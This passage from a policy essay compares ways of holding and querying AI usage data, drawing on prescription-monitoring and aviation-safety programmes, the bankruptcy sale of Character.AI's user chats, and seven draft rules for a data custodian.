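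The argument is convincing for reports of harm, which users and doctors can send to a regulator without the company's help. It is weaker for usage data, because the regulator would still get its figures from the company. The regulator would need a second source or the right to inspect the company's records to check those figures. Ansari describes one possible source. Google's cloud platform keeps prompts and replies for 60 days for certain advanced models, including some of Anthropic's, whatever the developer's own policy. An inspector could compare the volume in Google's logs with what Anthropic reported for that platform.

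### Selling the data through a commercial firm

A commercial firm could start collecting AI usage data without a new law or a public budget. IQVIA funds its service with fees from clients, who can look up the figures they have licensed. Its records come from pharmacies, so a drug maker can't quietly rewrite them. But pharmacies can withhold records, and IQVIA can refuse to let clients show its figures to outsiders. A breach could expose coded histories of patients' prescriptions over many years, with their doctors' names attached.

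For AI, the difficulty is finding acceptable buyers for the data. The most eager buyers would probably be advertisers and AI companies that want information about their rivals, and privacy and competition rules should prevent those sales. A firm that could sell only to regulators and researchers would probably still need public money, and its owners could later sell the firm to someone who wanted to use the data differently.

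### An open file in England

The NHS Business Services Authority pays English pharmacies for the National Health Service prescriptions they dispense, which total more than a billion items a year. Pharmacies have to submit their prescriptions to be paid, so the authority gets nearly complete records without negotiating for them. Every month it publishes how much of each drug each general practice prescribed, with a delay of about two months.

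Anyone can download the files, so nobody can refuse a query. Taxpayers fund the work, though paying the pharmacies would incur most of the cost anyway. Researchers at Oxford turn the files into charts on a free website, OpenPrescribing, and anyone who doubts the charts can repeat the calculations from the same data. The published files contain no patient details, but a breach of the payment records behind them could identify patients.

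This openness also helps drug companies, which can use the file to choose which practices to visit. The authority can't stop them, because it publishes the data under an open licence. The file also leaves out private prescriptions. Most people in Britain who take the new obesity injections pay for them privately, so the file misses much of that use, just as IQVIA's data missed some direct sales in the United States.

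A similar file for AI would list how much each company's products are used for each purpose. Safety researchers could calculate and publish rates of harm without asking permission, but AI companies, which compete in a way that general practices don't, could track each other's sales.

### State databases and the police

All fifty American states hold more sensitive records in prescription-monitoring programmes, which are databases of sales of opioids and other controlled drugs. Pharmacies must report each sale and the patient's name, usually within a day. Doctors and pharmacists can look up a patient before prescribing or dispensing more. States pay for the databases, often with federal grants.

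Suppose a man collects a month's supply of oxycodone from each of six pharmacies, using prescriptions from five doctors, and pays cash. Each pharmacy sees one ordinary sale. His insurer has no record of the sales because he never makes a claim. A national count includes the six prescriptions but doesn't show that one person filled them all. Only the state's database shows that he has six months' supply, because it links the sales to his name.

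The police can use the same database. In 2013 a detective in Utah, investigating the theft of drugs from ambulances, searched the prescription records of all 480 employees of the local fire authority. Prosecutors charged two of them with prescription fraud, unrelated to the thefts, and later dropped the charges. Utah then began to require a warrant. Such state rules don't always bind federal agencies. Oregon required a court order, but in 2017 a federal appeals court held that the Drug Enforcement Administration could use its own subpoenas, which don't need a judge's approval.

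A breach is also much more serious when the records include names. In 2009 a hacker claimed to have taken more than 8 million patient records from Virginia's prescription monitoring programme and demanded $10 million for their return.

Someone who splits a request for weapon instructions among several chatbots is acting much like the man who used six pharmacies. A pool could catch this only by recording what each named person asked every AI company. Ansari observes that monitoring individual queries is legally closer to surveillance of communications than to financial reporting. That is too intrusive for a general usage count, so the companies' investigators should handle such cases.

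### A non-profit that airlines trust

American airlines compare their safety records through a programme called ASIAS. They supply data from aircraft recorders and reports in which pilots describe their own mistakes. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) pays MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government, to analyse this material. MITRE neither competes with the airlines nor regulates them.

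A board drawn from the FAA and the industry approves each study. MITRE's analysts then run it on the airlines' data and leave the airlines' names out of the results. Participation is voluntary, so an airline that objects can leave. Federal law protects the material from public-records requests, but a breach could still expose pilots' admissions and an airline's near misses.

Pooling these data can change the explanation for a problem. An airline that records a few warnings that its planes are flying too close to a hill may blame its crews, but if every airline records them in the same place, the route is a more likely cause.

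Airlines share their data because it is kept secret, but that secrecy also limits how others can use it. In 2013 the Department of Transportation's inspector general found that the FAA's own safety inspectors had little access to the pooled data. A researcher could not use the published results to compare airlines the way FDA scientists compared cerivastatin with other statins. Hiding company names would also work less well for AI, because it has far fewer large companies than aviation has airlines.

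Ansari concludes from aviation that reporting should be separate from legal liability, and that operators, regulators and accident investigators should be separate organisations. Otherwise operators may suppress reports, or regulators may politicise them. This is in tension with Ansari's other recommendation, that a regulator should run the reporting, because companies may be less candid with a body that can fine them. One way around this is to send reports of harm to the regulator and usage figures to a custodian with no power to punish.

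### Sending the question to the data

Sentinel, the network the FDA funds to study drugs already on the market, leaves patients' records with health plans and care providers. It had 18 members when *Distributed Regression Analysis Application in Large Distributed Data Networks* described it. *A Query Workflow Design to Perform Automatable Distributed Regression Analysis* reports that members convert their records to a common format and that an operations centre regularly checks the converted data.

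When the FDA has a question, the operations centre writes a program to answer it. Each member runs the program behind its own firewall and returns totals, which the centre combines. Members can refuse because, as *Dynamic Dossier in the Cloud* explains, each one controls its response to a query.

The FDA's legal powers remove one common delay, review by a research ethics board. A pilot study of diabetes drugs in pregnancy used data from 15 members but did not need this review because it came under the agency's public health authority, according to *Use of Antidiabetic drugs during pregnancy among U.S. women with Livebirth deliveries*.

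A breach of the operations centre would usually expose only totals, while a breach of one member would expose that member's patient records. But individual records are sometimes shared too. *Developing a PRogram to Educate and Sensitize Caregivers* describes a trial on inappropriate prescribing to people with Alzheimer's disease, in which two health plans used the network's method to find eligible patients and then sent de-identified individual records to a university for analysis.

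*Common data models and data standards for tabular health data* reports that Sentinel's data include 22.3 billion pharmacy sales and 500.1 million patient identifiers from 2000 to 2024. The United States has about 340 million people, and much of the difference probably comes from people who changed health plans and received a new identifier. A count of AI users would have the same problem, because someone who uses both ChatGPT and Claude would appear twice.

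The FDA Sentinel Initiative also runs some queries on TriNetX, a commercial platform that gathers records from health care organisations. In February 2024, Sentinel used data from 59 of these organisations to count users of 51 drugs approved in 2021. The number of people using the migraine drug atogepant rose from 480 in the first year to 7,410 in the second and 12,020 in the third. TriNetX rounds every count up to the nearest 10 to protect privacy. This hardly affects the atogepant figures, but a count of 10 for the cholesterol drug evinacumab could represent anywhere from one to ten users. Running the same query later might give different numbers because the network keeps changing.

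Sentinel's design would suit AI conversations, which are too private to copy into a central database. But the health plans in Sentinel don't make the drugs they are asked about, and they pay for patients' treatment when a drug causes harm. An AI company would run queries about its own product. A distributed network for AI would therefore need outside auditors, who are less necessary for Sentinel.

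### What happened to Character.AI's conversations

Character.AI lets people chat with invented characters, some of which pose as therapists. Jones (2026) recounts in *Character.AI's December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids' Data* that during a test by consumer groups, one of these therapist characters told the tester, "Anything you share here stays just between you and me."

Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. In its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026), the company announced that it wanted to sell its assets "free and clear" of other claims. The assets included private chats from more than 21 million American accounts, over 2.1 million of them registered to minors, according to the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Opposes Asset Sale of Character.AI Amid Child Safety Concerns* (2026). They also included location data and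 the risk scores the company had given to users it flagged, as Hong (2026) reported in *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday*.

In October, 39 states and the District of Columbia listed nine conditions that any buyer of Character.ai and its data should meet. The draft contract of 5 November included none of them, according to *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions* (Rijo, 2026).

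On 14 November, Character.AI chose Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC as the opening bidder, at $10 million. The bidder had been in existence for one day, and Character.AI later asked the court to keep the name of its financial backer secret. The signed contract reached the court on 16 November, two days before the deadline for objecting to the choice of bidder. Rijo (2026), in *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent*, describes its main terms on user data:

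- The court's order had to let chats and account data move to the buyer without anyone's further consent.
- Character.AI's assurances about privacy and consent would lapse when the sale closed.
- The buyer would not be liable for users' earlier conversations with the chatbots.
- The court's order could not impose duties that the buyer had not accepted.

The attorneys general of 41 states and the District of Columbia objected, arguing that state law barred the sale of users' personal information. They asked the court to exclude at least children's conversations and other sensitive data from the sale. Duncan (2026) noted in *AG Rayfield Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character AI Users' Private Chats* that the buyer would not have to honour requests to delete data. Jones wanted the court to pause the sale until it knew whether Character.AI had been entitled to the data it used to build its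 models.

Smirks and Pangs won the auction on 1 December with a bid of more than $32 million. That included $24.7 million in cash, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). The sale now excludes the accounts and data of users under 18, which meets one of the states' demands.

In *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), the company denies that it is selling to a "data buyer". The new owner will keep the service running, and users will keep their chat histories. That is a reasonable point for people who still use the app, but those who left long ago gain nothing from the transfer. The company offers them only a general commitment to high safety and privacy standards. The court is due to consider the sale on 7 and 8 December.

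A custodian that held only weekly totals would have much less data to sell if it became insolvent. It would still need rules for insolvency, because each company's figures would be valuable to competitors.

### Choosing a holder

| Holder and example | How a query travels | Who can refuse | Who pays | What a breach could expose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI company (Anthropic) | The company runs an outsider's question and reviews the answer | The company | The company | Whole conversations |
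| Commercial firm (IQVIA) | Clients look up licensed figures | Data suppliers and the firm | Clients | Coded patient histories and doctors' names |
| Public body with open data (England) | Anyone downloads a file | Almost nobody | Taxpayers | Payment records that identify patients |
| Public body with a closed database (US states) | Authorised users search for a named patient | The state, within limits set by federal law | States, often with federal grants | Named patients' controlled drugs |
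| Non-profit (MITRE) | A board approves a study and analysts run it | The board and each airline | The FAA | Flight data and pilots' reports |
| Distributed network (Sentinel) | Members run a shared program and return totals | Each member | The FDA | Mostly totals at the centre, but full records at a member |

The best choice for AI would probably combine the last two. A non-profit custodian would hold the weekly totals and send detailed questions to the companies, which would run them on their own computers. A regulator would receive reports of harm directly, and could order a company to supply missing figures or let an inspector see its logs. The custodian would never hold users' conversations, and a company under suspicion could not refuse to answer.

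Public money or a levy on the companies could pay for the custodian. A levy would be safe only if the law fixed the amount, because a company that could withdraw its money might use that power to influence the results. In a country where the law protects the national statistical office's independence, that office could also be the custodian, which might be quicker than setting up a new non-profit.

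There are good objections to this plan. It would need three kinds of organisation to cooperate, a regulator could put political pressure on the custodian, and companies might challenge the reporting law in court. A simpler voluntary scheme could start sooner, but the companies that most needed watching could stay out of it.

### Seven draft rules

Any custodian of the totals would need rules that its users and the companies accept in advance. Most of the rules below address failures in the history of prescription data.

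1. Nobody may use the data for marketing. Drug makers used prescriber-level data to target doctors, and Vermont's attempt to restrict this by law failed in the Supreme Court. The custodian should put the ban in its contracts with users. A court might still treat it as a government restriction on speech if a law dictated the wording.

2. Approved researchers may publish their findings. Companies would have 15 working days to point out private information, security risks and factual errors, but the custodian would decide what to remove and the publication would mark each removal. IQVIA's clients need its consent to show data to outsiders, and safety warnings should not depend on such permission.

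3. The custodian announces every gap. It would mark figures that it had estimated, note late reports and changed definitions, and keep old versions available. IQVIA does not ordinarily announce short imputations, and the FDA noticed the error in fentanyl sales by comparing new figures with old ones.

4. Outsiders test the privacy of the data before release. IMS Health kept its own analysis secret, and the codes on South Korean patients' records proved easy to undo. The custodian should publish both the standard for the test and the result.

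5. Competitors see market totals only after a delay. The regulator would get each company's figures at once, while other companies and the public would get rounded totals three months later. Drug makers can see each other's sales within weeks, which would be riskier among AI companies. The custodian could release a figure sooner to support a safety warning.

6. The categories are open to everyone. A rival custodian could use the same definitions and classifier, so it would not face the kind of dispute that IMS Health's map of Germany caused. Companies might adjust their systems to suit a published classifier, so the custodian should keep some of its test conversations secret.

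7. The terms for insolvency and legal demands are fixed from the start. If the custodian closed, its data would go to a successor that had accepted the same rules, or the custodian would delete them. It would release confidential data to the police or a court only on a judge's order, and would publish the number of demands each year. The search of Utah firefighters' records shows why the rule on police access is necessary, while the rule on insolvency comes from Character.AI's case.

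The privacy test could build on the standard Anthropic used in its pilot. Following draft European guidance, Anthropic checks that nobody can single out a person in the data, match the data to other records about that person, or infer anything specific about an individual. It assumes a competent attacker who uses any public information and has the best AI models.

However, Anthropic's standard relies partly on each study using a new random sample from a different period, and Anthropic would revisit the standard if it followed users over time. A weekly count would measure the same things about many of the same people each time. Testers should therefore examine many weeks together, because a change from one week to the next might reveal something that neither week's figures would show alone.

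A contract may not be enough to secure the insolvency rule, because American bankruptcy courts can set aside some terms that take effect only when a company becomes insolvent. It would be safer for a separate trust to own the data and let the custodian use them, so that the data never become part of the custodian's assets.

In lawsuits, the custodian could insist on a protective order, as IQVIA does in American cases. The rules should also specify the country where the custodian keeps its data. As Ansari points out, a user, an AI company and the data centre that processes a query may be in different countries, each with its own laws.

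### Testing the rules on a rise in medical use

Suppose health conversations with model B jump from 3 million to 9 million in a week, and the number of people having them rises from 1.8 million to 5 million. These figures are invented. A regulator wants to know what happened and whether anyone is in danger.

With a central pool of totals, the custodian's software flags the jump as soon as the weekly figures arrive. An analyst checks the notes on gaps and finds no late reports or changes to the classifier. She sees that health conversations with other models have fallen by 1 million. Even if all of those conversations had moved to model B, they would explain only a sixth of the rise. The figures for each product show that 5 million of the extra conversations came from a new telehealth app built on the model. She can tell the regulator that morning, without asking any company's permission.

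But the pooled data doesn't show what people are asking. The rise might come from harmless questions about hay fever, or from parents asking how much paracetamol to give a baby.

In a distributed network, the custodian can find out by writing a program that counts questions about drug doses and sending it to model B's maker, which runs it on its stored conversations. The share of conversations with such questions has risen from 4 to 12 per cent, and their number from 120,000 to 1.08 million. The regulator now has good reason to test the app's answers about doses.

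With only a distributed network, the regulator might not have known to ask. The network could run the same query every week, but it would have to store the totals somewhere, which would create a central pool. Querying the network would also take longer, because the custodian has to write and test the program and the company's lawyers may want to review it.

The company also has a reason to prefer a low count, because its own product is under suspicion and a result of 12 per cent could lead to an investigation. To test the program, an auditor could add 1,000 artificial questions about doses to the conversations before it runs. If the program counted only 400 of them, the number of real questions would probably be well above 1.08 million.

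The seven draft rules would let the company delay its answer for months. An eighth should require companies to answer urgent questions within, say, five working days and let them refuse only for reasons of privacy or security. A company that disagreed could appeal to the regulator.

The delay on market totals would mean that outside researchers saw the jump three months late. The custodian could let approved researchers see recent figures under a confidentiality agreement that allowed them to publish once it was safe. The regulator could warn doctors about the telehealth app immediately without revealing model B's total use.

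Others would want the same information. A drug company might ask which medicines people were discussing, and the custodian would refuse under the ban on using the data for marketing. A prosecutor might want the names of people who had asked about abortion pills. The custodian would have no names to give, but she could still go to the AI company, which would have the conversations.
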